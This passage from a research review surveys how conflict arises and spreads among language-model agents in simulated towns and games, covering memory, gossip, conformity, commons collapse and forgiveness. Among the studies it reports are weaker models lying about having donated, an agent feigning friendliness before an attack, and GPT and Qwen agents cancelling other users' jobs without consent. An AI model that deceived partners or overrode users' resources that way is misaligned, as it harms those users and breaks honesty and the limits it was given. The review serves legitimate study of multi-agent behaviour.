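Only the fixed window has direct evidence to support it, and the best length depends on the model and the game. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 99 per cent of the time with three rounds of history and 58 per cent with ten. Gemma did best with two rounds and almost never cooperated with one.

Gradual decay may keep the wrong memories. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a system in which important memories fade more slowly than trivial ones. After 30 simulated days, the system retained 82 per cent of critical facts and used 55 per cent of the storage. This is useful for an assistant that has to remember a user's allergies, but in a feud the same rule would preserve the memory of the arson and lose the friendly conversations. Mem0's version deletes nothing, so an agent can still recall an old injury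 whenever it is relevant, as it always is when the offender is nearby.

Summaries can reduce 80 rounds to one sentence, but the wording matters because the same record could become "we have mostly cooperated" or "this agent has betrayed me six times." *Think-Before-Speak* (2026), which simulates group discussions, bases each agent's summary on its profile, so agents that heard the same remarks can remember them differently. In a dispute, each side could then be convinced that the other started it, and contrite strategies fail when this happens.

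Selective deletion could target old grievances. *TEPA* (2026) proposes a memory that withdraws a stored item when newer evidence contradicts it. The paper tests this on changing facts and defines a measure of how much worse an agent does with outdated memories than with none. In a quarrel, this rule could withdraw "Blackbox attacks me" once Blackbox has behaved peacefully. It would need a threshold so that a single friendly act couldn't erase a long record of violence. *FSFM* (2026) argues more broadly for selective forgetting, but for the sake of efficiency, memory quality and security, not peace between agents.

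Liu and colleagues list selective forgetting and summaries as future work. Their invented records come closest to a test of memory editing. These records restored cooperation better than a short memory window did, but they did so by giving agents false information about their partners. An agent that reads a record of 78 invented rounds of cooperation can't tell a reliable partner from one that exploited it in all 78 rounds.

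### When forgetting invites another attack

Memory also protects agents. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, a study of how people remember those who helped or harmed them, notes that an error-prone memory would encourage partners to cheat.

In a two-player game, very little memory is needed to prevent this. With the usual payoffs, a defector loses more from retaliation in the next round than it gained by defecting, so remembering one round is enough to deter a single defection, provided that the victim acts on what it remembers. The short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent in the public goods game could see its partners defecting in nearly every round but still contributed more than a third of the time, so its losses came from how it responded to the evidence rather than from a lack of evidence.

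Forgetting is riskier in a town, where a victim may not meet the attacker again for days. If memories expire after a fixed time, a thief can stay away until the victim has forgotten and then steal again. Letting memories expire after a set number of meetings between the two agents would avoid this. It would also end feuds between agents that meet often, which the Smallville score prolongs.

Deleting the original record may not end the conflict. In Emergence World, a punch can leave traces in all three of the victim's memories. If a program removes only the event record, the relationship file may still mark the attacker as an enemy, with no record of why. The victim then can't weigh the punch against the attacker's later good conduct. Smallville's reflections contain pointers to the records behind them, so a program could use these to find and delete the conclusions too. But it would have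 to do the same for the attacker, who remembers the victim's retaliation, and for every agent that saw the fight or heard about it.

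## How does a dispute between two agents spread to the rest?

Other agents often see or hear about a fight, and they can become part of it through judgment or imitation. Some decide who was at fault and refuse to deal with that side. Others start to behave like the agents around them, even if they have no view on the quarrel. Researchers have mostly studied judgment in games about helping strangers, and imitation in experiments on opinions and word choice. Few of these studies involve punches or thefts, so they are better evidence about how blame and habits spread than about violence.

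### Judging someone else's quarrel

Two agents who keep meeting can reciprocate directly. Agents who never meet again can still help those known to have helped others, which game theorists call indirect reciprocity. They usually study it with a donation game, in which a donor can accept a loss to give a recipient a larger benefit.

Suppose agents alternate between donor and recipient, and an agent that refuses once never receives help again. A donor that helps loses points now and gains points in the next round, when it is the recipient. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, helping is worthwhile as long as γ is at least the points lost divided by the points gained. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this condition is enough to make stable cooperation possible, whether everyone sees every action or agents only hear about actions through public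 gossip. But universal refusal is also stable, because an agent that expects no help from anyone has no reason to give any.

Most reputation rules let an agent regain a good reputation, because otherwise the punishment for a mistake would never end. Under image scoring, helping is good and refusing to help is bad, whoever the recipient is. Under simple standing, the only bad act is refusing to help an agent with a good reputation. Stern judging also counts helping an agent with a bad reputation as bad.

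In this example, four agents all start with good reputations. A refuses to help B for no reason, which gives A a bad reputation under all three rules. C then has a chance to help A. The table shows what D will think of C, depending on whether C helps and whether D knows about A's refusal.

| Rule | C refuses A, D knows | C refuses A, D doesn't know | C helps A, D knows | C helps A, D doesn't know |
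|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

If every agent knows everything that has happened, the reputation rules "simple standing" and "stern judging" stop the chain of refusals. D sees that C had a reason to refuse A, so D helps C, and the dispute ends after two refusals.

Under image scoring, C's refusal to help A gives C a bad reputation even though A deserved it, so D refuses C, the next agent refuses D, and so on. If agents alternate between giving and receiving, each refuser meets one donor before it can restore its reputation by helping someone. Each refusal therefore causes one more, and the branching number is one, as it is for two tit-for-tat players, except that this chain passes from stranger to stranger. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*,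 later theoretical work found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents make errors.

### When agents disagree about what happened

If D missed A's refusal, D thinks A is good, so C's refusal looks unprovoked. Under all three rules, D then marks C as bad and refuses to help C. Under simple standing or stern judging, the agents that saw everything still consider C good, so they mark D as bad and refuse to help D. These refusals also look unprovoked to D, so one missed event has set D against the group even though D follows the same rule as everyone else.

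A disagreement about one agent can also lead to disagreements about others. Suppose C thinks A is bad and D thinks A is good. Under stern judging, C and D will draw opposite conclusions about anyone who deals with A. If a fifth agent helps A, D approves and C disapproves, and if it refuses, their judgments are reversed. A is a recipient once before its next turn as donor, so each disagreement produces a new one before A's own conduct can settle the old one. Under simple standing, C and D disagree only about a refusal, because both approve of helping. Under image scoring, neither considers A's reputation, so they always agree about an act they both saw.

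Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied the "leading eight", rules that earlier research had found could maintain cooperation when everyone shares the same information. The eight include simple standing and stern judging (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026, *The Reciprocity Gradient*). When agents kept private opinions and sometimes misperceived an action, most of the eight were no longer stable, and the rest could not sustain full cooperation. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, also found that private opinions make cooperation unstable.

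The size of the problem depends on the rule. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for how reputations change when 1 per cent of intended donations fail and agents misremember 1 per cent of their judgments. The first two columns of figures in the table below come from applying those equations to a population in which every agent helps those it considers good and refuses the rest. The last column gives the paper's own results for 100 agents who can also choose to help everyone or no one, and who tend to copy more successful agents. Each figure is the percentage of encounters in which the donor helps. The table adds shunning, a harsher rule under which the only good act is helping a good agent.

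| Rule | Shared opinions | Private opinions | Shared opinions, changing strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 33 | 33 | 51 |
| Simple standing | 97 | 87 | 75 |
| Stern judging | 97 | 50 | 96 |
| Shunning | 33 | 1 | 24 |

When agents' opinions are private, stern judging does no better than chance. Private opinions harm simple standing much less, because agents who disagree about A can still agree about those who help A. Image scoring does badly with public opinions and no worse with private ones.

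Simple standing loses its advantage when agents can change strategy. Agents that help everyone always look good under this rule, so they can spread, and agents that help no one can then probably exploit them. Pires and colleagues found that when opinions were also private, only rules close to image scoring kept cooperation at a moderate level. Under a rule close to stern judging, cooperation fell almost to zero.

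### How language models judge a refusal

Pires and colleagues also tested which of these rules language models follow. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help another person, for example with money or food. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B generally called helping good and refusing bad. Nearly all of them would therefore make D's mistake, because an agent that missed A's offence would consider A good and blame C.

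The models disagreed much more about bad recipients. Most approved of helping them, but they differed on how to judge a refusal to help. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, so it would tend to blame C even if it were told what A had done. Newer and larger models in most families were closer to simple standing and more likely to excuse C. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

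Two agents running on different models could therefore see the same events and still disagree about C. Pires and colleagues did not test this, because everyone in their simulated populations relied on the same model. Their simulations also represent people who adopt a model's judgments, not language model agents making their own choices. The models are now old, but the differences between models in the same family suggest that an upgrade could change how an agent assigns blame. Nearly all the models' judgments also varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names in the description, and even more with the situation.

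Instructions can also change the rule. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. This shift would help if opinions were private, but if they were shared, it would replace a rule that can stop a chain of refusals with one that keeps it going.

### Gossip as a remedy

D could have learned of A's refusal through gossip before blaming C. In *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), Hilbe's team reports some numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. Equations from Pires and colleagues also show that if gossip settled half of the disagreements under stern judging, the share of encounters in which donors help would rise from 50 to 87 per cent.

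Those equations treat gossip as one agent copying another's opinion, which makes opinions more alike but not necessarily more accurate. The group could just as well settle on D's version of events, and C would then lose its good reputation with everyone.

Zhu and colleagues tested gossip with eight language models in a donation game where no two agents met twice. Each agent was prompted to pursue its own long-term interest. After each decision, the recipient could broadcast a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows the percentage of donors who helped in the version with no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

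| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |

With gossip, the average cooperation rate rose from about 6 to 86 per cent, which is strong evidence that gossip can support cooperation, although results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied a lot between runs. Gossip had much less effect when the agents knew which round was the last. The models trained to reason before answering then mostly refused to help, as game theory predicts, while some of the others kept helping.

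The models also differed in the tone of their gossip. Most praised donors who helped, but when a donor refused, the reasoning models mostly criticised it and the others mostly made neutral comments. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed what the numbers meant.

The game favours gossip in some ways. Without gossip, agents knew nothing about their partners, so refusing to donate was the sensible choice, whereas agents in a town meet repeatedly and can learn from experience. The reported scores also imply that each agent made only four donation decisions per run, which left little time for a feud to develop. Finally, gossiping carried no penalty in the game, but an agent that reports a crime in a town may face revenge (see the section on rules and punishment).

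### False and hostile gossip

In Zhu and colleagues' game, the recipient reports on the donor. So if C refuses A because of what A did to B, A tells the group about the refusal. A has good reason to leave out its own offence, and listeners who believe A will blame C.

Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lies by adding two agents who never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. Capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the liars. In another test, where donors could describe their own actions, strong reasoning models mostly reported honestly. Weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their own earnings in the long run.

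In these tests, liars usually did not profit, but an accusation can do harm even if the accuser gains nothing. Zhu and colleagues compared the earnings of the two sides. To measure the harm, they would also have to count how often an innocent agent lost help after a false accusation, and check whether others then turned on the agents that had refused to help.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) examined how far gossip should travel. Their agents were programs that learned by trial and error, not language models. Each agent formed opinions of the agents it could see and averaged these with the opinions of agents within a set distance. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, they cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds when they had reputations and defected almost all the time when they did not. How far gossip travelled made little difference, probably because the groups changed every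 round and each agent soon met most of the others.

The reach of gossip mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that regrow only if some are left nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent. Without reputations, the agents learned to strip the trees, and the average harvest fell to about 50 apples. It rose above 110 when agents had reputations, and they fired at each other less. The wider the gossip spread, the larger and more sustainable the harvest became.

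However, when opinions reached everyone, the harvest was shared less equally and peacefulness was slightly lower than with local gossip or no gossip. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then becomes a target for the whole group, and that repeated removals may keep it from recovering. This can happen because, under the rules, firing at an agent with a bad reputation does not hurt the attacker's own reputation. With local gossip, the agents kept most of the larger harvest without these drawbacks.

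Wu and Silva assumed that all gossip was truthful, so their experiment didn't test the effect of lies. They also rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation, so some of the cooperation was built into the scoring. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earned one extra point per round, while the difference between the best and worst reputation was worth two.

How widely gossip travels affects both how far disputes spread and how often they start. If agents use image scoring and only a quarter of them hear about each refusal, each refusal causes a quarter of a further refusal on average, and a dispute soon dies out. If everyone hears, this branching number rises to one. But an agent can then expect to lose everyone's help if it refuses without a reason, so far fewer disputes may start. Under simple standing, with accurate information, gossip deters unjustified refusals without causing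 a chain of further ones. There is more direct evidence that gossip supports cooperation among language model agents than that it spreads quarrels, but Zhu and colleagues did not start with a quarrel and follow it through the group.

### Following the majority

Agents may also copy hostile behaviour without blaming anyone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly language models follow a majority. It tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs. In a typical run, 50 copies of a model each held one of the two opinions. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents saw no arguments and had no memory, even of their own previous opinion.

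Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed this formula for almost all models and pairs:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here β is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own preference for the first opinion. If β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of them support the second. A group that starts with such a majority would settle at about 96 per cent support for the second opinion, even though each agent slightly prefers the first.

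A majority like this can last if β is greater than one and the preference *h*, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

With β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for the Gemini model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the majority lasted from those where the group returned to its preferred opinion.

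They call a lasting majority of this kind "collective misalignment", but the term only means that the group ended up on the opposite side from the one it would have reached if it had started evenly split. Many of the opinions are political positions or matters of taste, so neither side is necessarily harmful.

### How many agents it takes to tip a group

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the formula predicts that 15 stubborn agents would tip a group of 50 ordinary ones away from its preferred opinion, and that the group would not return to it after they left. Only six stubborn agents holding the preferred opinion would be enough to bring the group back, because the ordinary agents already lean that way.

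The number of stubborn agents needed to change a majority varied widely in the experiments. For one pair of opinions about sex and gender, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the majority among 50 ordinary Gemma agents, but even 225 had no lasting effect when the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent can be enough in some groups with weak preferences. Agents respond to the majority they see, so a small minority that posts more often than the rest could have the effect of a larger one.

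If hostile acts spread in the same way, a short wave of theft could lead a group to keep stealing long after the original thieves had gone. A strong preference against stealing would prevent this. De Marzo and colleagues tested only opinions, which an agent can adopt without losing anything or harming anyone. There is also little evidence of imitation in the mixed town, where Kade robbed the agent that had burned Kade's home but did not commit arson.

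Group size also matters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and they remember their last five encounters. Flint and colleagues measured how likely four models were to pick each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run with the models themselves.

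In small groups, early chance events often decided which word won. Larger groups settled on the same word more consistently from run to run. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups chose the more common winner in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

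Llama 3.1 agents with no memories slightly preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this. If hostile habits spread the same way, a town of ten agents might turn violent in some runs and stay peaceful in others, while a much larger population of the same agents would almost always have the same outcome, whether violent or peaceful. However, choosing matching words involves none of the conflicts of interest that lead to theft.

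### Spreading cooperation instead

The same influence can make a group more cooperative. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once* with a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, each team discussed its move and then decided by majority vote. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. They left out examples with retaliatory reasoning, so the resulting "seed" agents learned to argue for cooperation even after the other team had defected.

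Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one member with a seed raised this to 62.2 per cent, and teams made up only of seeds reached 95.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on general reasoning examples had hardly any effect, so the content of the training mattered. Some of the cooperation continued after the seeds were gone. When Hsing and colleagues replaced three seeds with unmodified agents, cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent.

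Much of the seeds' influence seems to have come from their arguments. When a single seed could only announce its vote, cooperation was 38 per cent. The results with three or four muted seeds are hard to interpret. That many seeds hold a majority of the votes, so their team should always cooperate if they all vote for it, yet the reported rate was 50 per cent. Muting the seeds may have changed how they voted, or the figure may include an opposing team without seeds.

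Hsing and colleagues trained one agent, the seed, to argue for defection and placed it in a team of Llama 3.1 8B agents, whose cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent. This is clearer evidence that one agent can reduce a group's cooperation than the mixed results with a single long-memory player. A seed trained to argue for cooperation raised it in the same kind of team from 63 to 97 per cent.

Larger teams were easier to influence. With ten or 15 members, a single cooperative seed brought cooperation to at least 98 per cent in both scenarios tested. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in a scenario about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in one about a trade war. Hsing and colleagues think larger teams respond better because each argument reaches more listeners, who may then repeat it.

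It took many more seeds when agents dealt with one another in pairs. Hsing and colleagues placed 100 agents in a version of Sugarscape where they had to trade sugar and spice to survive. Without seeds, agents with neutral prompts became less cooperative over time, and 75 per cent of them starved. Agents with five or fewer successful trades came to value cooperation less and their own interests more, while those with more than 20 moved towards cooperation. Failed trades may have made agents selfish, but selfish agents may also have been worse at trading.

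Late in the simulation, the neutral agents completed 18 per cent of their attempted trades with each other when there were no seeds, 10 per cent when a fifth of the population were seeds and 55 per cent when half were. Agents in a town argue in front of everyone at the town hall, but they usually trade, steal and fight with one other agent at a time. Hsing and colleagues tested their uncooperative seed only in team discussions, so it is unclear whether hostile agents would also have to make up such a large share of the population to change how the others treat one another in pairs.

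## When does conflict bring down the whole group?

Most of the agents that starved in that trading simulation made too few successful trades to live on. A quarrel can also leave agents without enough to live on if it ends mutual aid, because those short of food or credits then find nobody willing to trade or give. Agents busy with threats and revenge may also have too little time left to earn or recharge. Some quarrels destroy things that everyone uses, such as a building or a power supply. If agents live off a common stock, a dispute can lead each one to take what it can before the others do.

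Violence and collapse don't always occur together, as the towns in Emergence World showed. To show that conflict caused a collapse, a study needs evidence that the group would have survived without the conflict.

### How one large catch can empty a lake

In Piatti and colleagues' fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock left after fishing doubles each month. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If one agent takes 15 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the total catch is 55 tons, and the remaining 45 double to 90. The table shows the stock at the start of each later month, depending on how the agents respond.

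| Response from month 2 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent takes a tenth of the stock | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The overfisher still takes 15, the others take 7.5 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All go back to 10 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| The others take 15 once, then all take 10 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All take 15 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If the others match the overfisher, the lake is empty by the end of month 3. Each of them catches 31 tons in total, assuming the agents split the last 30 tons equally. If they cut back to 7.5 tons a month instead, each catches 92.5 tons over a year. Matching therefore punishes the overfisher but also greatly reduces the catch of the agents who do it. But cutting back lets the overfisher catch 180 tons over the year, which gives the others a reason to overfish too.

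A single round of retaliation is enough to empty the lake, even if every agent then returns to its old catch of 10 tons. Returning to cooperation would end the dispute in the prisoner's dilemma, but once only 40 tons of fish are left, the agents' old combined catch of 50 tons is more than the lake holds. They would have to drop to 4 tons each just to keep the stock from shrinking further. Even without retaliation, a fixed catch of 50 tons shrinks any stock *S* below 100, because 2(*S* − 50) is then less than *S*.

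### The original experiments

The fishery is one of three scenarios in GovSim, a simulation Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. The other two, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics. After each month's harvest, the agents can discuss what everyone took. The table shows how often the resource lasted the full 12 months in five runs of each scenario.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
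|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 7% |
| All others | 0% |

There was almost no open conflict. In discussions among the more successful models, about 1 per cent of remarks were excuses or punishments, while 54 per cent were negotiation and 45 per cent shared information. Agents that caught too much usually avoided the subject. Without discussions, the four best models overused the resource 22 per cent more.

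Piatti and colleagues also tested universalization, or asking what would happen if everyone did the same. In a sentence added to each agent's memory, they warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. But the warning also included the sustainable limit, so the agents may have benefited more from having the limit calculated for them than from the moral reasoning.

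In another test, four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three months before a fifth joined, told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. Five of 15 runs with the newcomer lasted the full year, compared with eight of 15 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The published averages don't show whether the others retaliated in the failed runs, and the newcomer's overuse alone could have exhausted the resource.

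### Newer models in similar games

Those models are now obsolete. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* that large models could sustain the resource with or without the universalization sentence.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested a similar game with four agents and a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, sustained the pool for 12 rounds in all five runs. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two of its five. But restraint is easier in this game than in GovSim, because taking $3 earns an agent 1 point and reduces its share of what remains by 0.75 points, so an agent that holds back gives up only a quarter of a point.

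Borah then made one agent a "king", which chose after the other three and could take everything they left. GPT-5 no longer sustained the pool in any run, and only GPT-4o still sustained it in every run. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took 96 per cent of what was available and the pool lasted a single round, which left no time for a conflict to develop.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), scarcity and short-sighted choices were enough to deplete a shared electricity reserve without any conflict. Four copies of the same model drew from the reserve but could neither communicate nor see what the others took, so they had no way to quarrel. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20 per cent above the maximum regrowth, the reserve was on average 39 to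 58 per cent below the level at which it regrows fastest. The agents could have avoided this, for example by switching off some of their flexible demand.

### When agents write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in the fishery write laws as short Python programs. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile a member. The software tested each proposal and showed the agents a preview of its effects, then put it to a majority vote. Laws that passed ran automatically in every later round.

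Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm ran eight models five times in each of three environments, with and without lawmaking. The last two columns show how often the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Environment | Sustainable catch once the lake stops shrinking | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
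|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

When resources were abundant, lawmaking raised survival by 22.5 percentage points. The increase may be due to chance, because the *p*-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. The survival measure counts a community as intact even if it exiled members, as long as nobody starved.

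Under fatal scarcity, the lake could still feed four agents, so exiling one early could have saved the rest. The agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Of the 118 exile proposals in this environment that named the agents to be exiled in the preview, 91 would have removed at least two agents, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents facing removal voted in favour 6 per cent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted in favour only 18 per cent of the time.

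The preview made a large difference. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents two versions of the same law. They approved it in 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent to be removed, and in 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later round. Most voters shown the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it.

Two changes each raised survival under fatal scarcity from one run in 40 (2.5 per cent) to 11 in 40 (27.5 per cent). When the models could reason at length before proposing and voting, all 11 groups that survived did so by reducing their membership. When the community started with a treasury of 100 units, ten of the 11 surviving groups kept all five members, because they could pass laws to share out the reserve.

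These groups collapsed because the agents took too much from a lake that could not feed them all, and because they could not agree on a remedy. Feuding was not the cause. Some groups might have survived if they had been more willing to exile members, although exile is itself a hostile act.

### Values, attacks and starvation

In CIVA, the simulation in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Human Values Matter* (2026), a successful attack kills the victim, removing it from the community, and gives its resources to the attacker. The main experiments began with 25 GPT-4o agents, which worked in three factories. Each agent consumed about one unit of resources a day and started with enough for roughly a week. Agents could also give resources away, spend them to create new residents, or merge factories.

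A community can starve here even without attacks, because factories are inefficient when they have few workers. If 25 agents spread evenly across the three factories, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 16 to 18 units a day, but the agents need about 25. If they all worked in one merged factory, they would produce almost 25. Distrust could therefore starve the community if it stopped the agents from agreeing to merge.

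Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' values by adding a few sentences to their prompts. To remove benevolence, they told agents to focus on their own advantage and disregard the well-being of others. When every agent had these instructions, the population quickly collapsed. Removing the value of security had the same effect.

They also varied the share of agents with such a prompt from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 25. The average population sometimes changed abruptly from one step to the next, which they interpret as a tipping point. The exact threshold is uncertain, because they ran each setting only three times. They put the threshold for removing benevolence near 25 per cent in one part of the paper and near 50 per cent in another.

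Another analysis estimated how many agents a community could lose and still recover. The estimate was the gap between the population at which a healthy community settles and the size below which it tends to die out. This gap was 19 agents with the original prompts and 5.4 when half the agents had the prompt against benevolence. With the smaller gap, a few deaths from attacks could be enough to start a decline that continues through starvation.

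Conflict accompanied these collapses and probably contributed to them. In one logged case, an agent without benevolence sent a weaker agent friendly messages to lower its guard before attacking. But the population curves combine deaths from attacks and starvation, and also depend on how many new residents the agents create. A prompt that rejected power also weakened the community, even though betrayal became less common. Those agents opposed hierarchy so strongly that they did little to expand, and their population kept declining.

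### More attacks but fewer extinctions

Fighting can even coincide with a better outcome for the group. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies, which could wear down a shared biosphere. They all lost if it reached zero. The agents were also told, falsely, that they could restore it.

When agents could not see their neighbours' resources, they rarely attacked, and 39 of 48 runs ended in extinction. When they could see those resources, attacks nearly tripled, but the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5 to 22.6 per cent. In further runs, Bhandary and colleagues let agents announce whom they planned to attack. The share of runs ending in extinction fell from 40 to 7 per cent. However, attacks became slightly more common, and the average share of agents that survived fell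 from 65 to 35 per cent.

One possible reason is that large armies damage the biosphere, and battles destroy military forces on both sides. Eliminating agents also leaves fewer of them to use up the biosphere. But agents that can see their neighbours may build different things, so these results don't show that the attacks themselves saved the biosphere.

### A separate agent for every user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied newer models on more ordinary tasks. In one task, four to 16 researchers each had an agent run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. Collapse here means the group completed little valuable work. The table compares the results with the best possible outcome.

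| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same task, perhaps because cancelling one job freed the budget for a more valuable one.

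Inaction seems to have done more damage than conflict. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Scores also tended to be lower when agents spent more on jobs they never finished.

In another task, agents placed a group order or booking in which one user had a special request. They made at least one change that went against this request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Conflict accompanied these failures, but Paliskara and colleagues found that many occurred simply because the agent completing the order had not yet read the message containing the request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent in an ordinary rerun.

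A third task required agents to fit urgent patients into a fully booked clinic by moving routine appointments. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of displacing someone else. Their success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent after changes that included stricter instructions to book a same-day visit and finish the booking before the call ended.

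## Do forgiveness and apology stop retaliation?

An agent can end a chain of retaliation by forgiving the other side, or it can apologise and hope to be forgiven. GPT-4, released in 2023, rarely forgave. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

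GPT-4 may have calculated this, because it knew how many rounds there were. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the program would defect only once, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. But it started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes.

### How forgiving are newer models?

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma to each model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative. The last column is calculated from these answers for a game in which two copies of the model play each other, one defects by accident, and neither makes another mistake.

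| Model | After being exploited | After mutual defection | After exploiting the other | Average rounds until both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 21 | 1 | 9 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| GPT-5 | 0 | About 50 | 27 | About 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 28 | 49 | About 4 |

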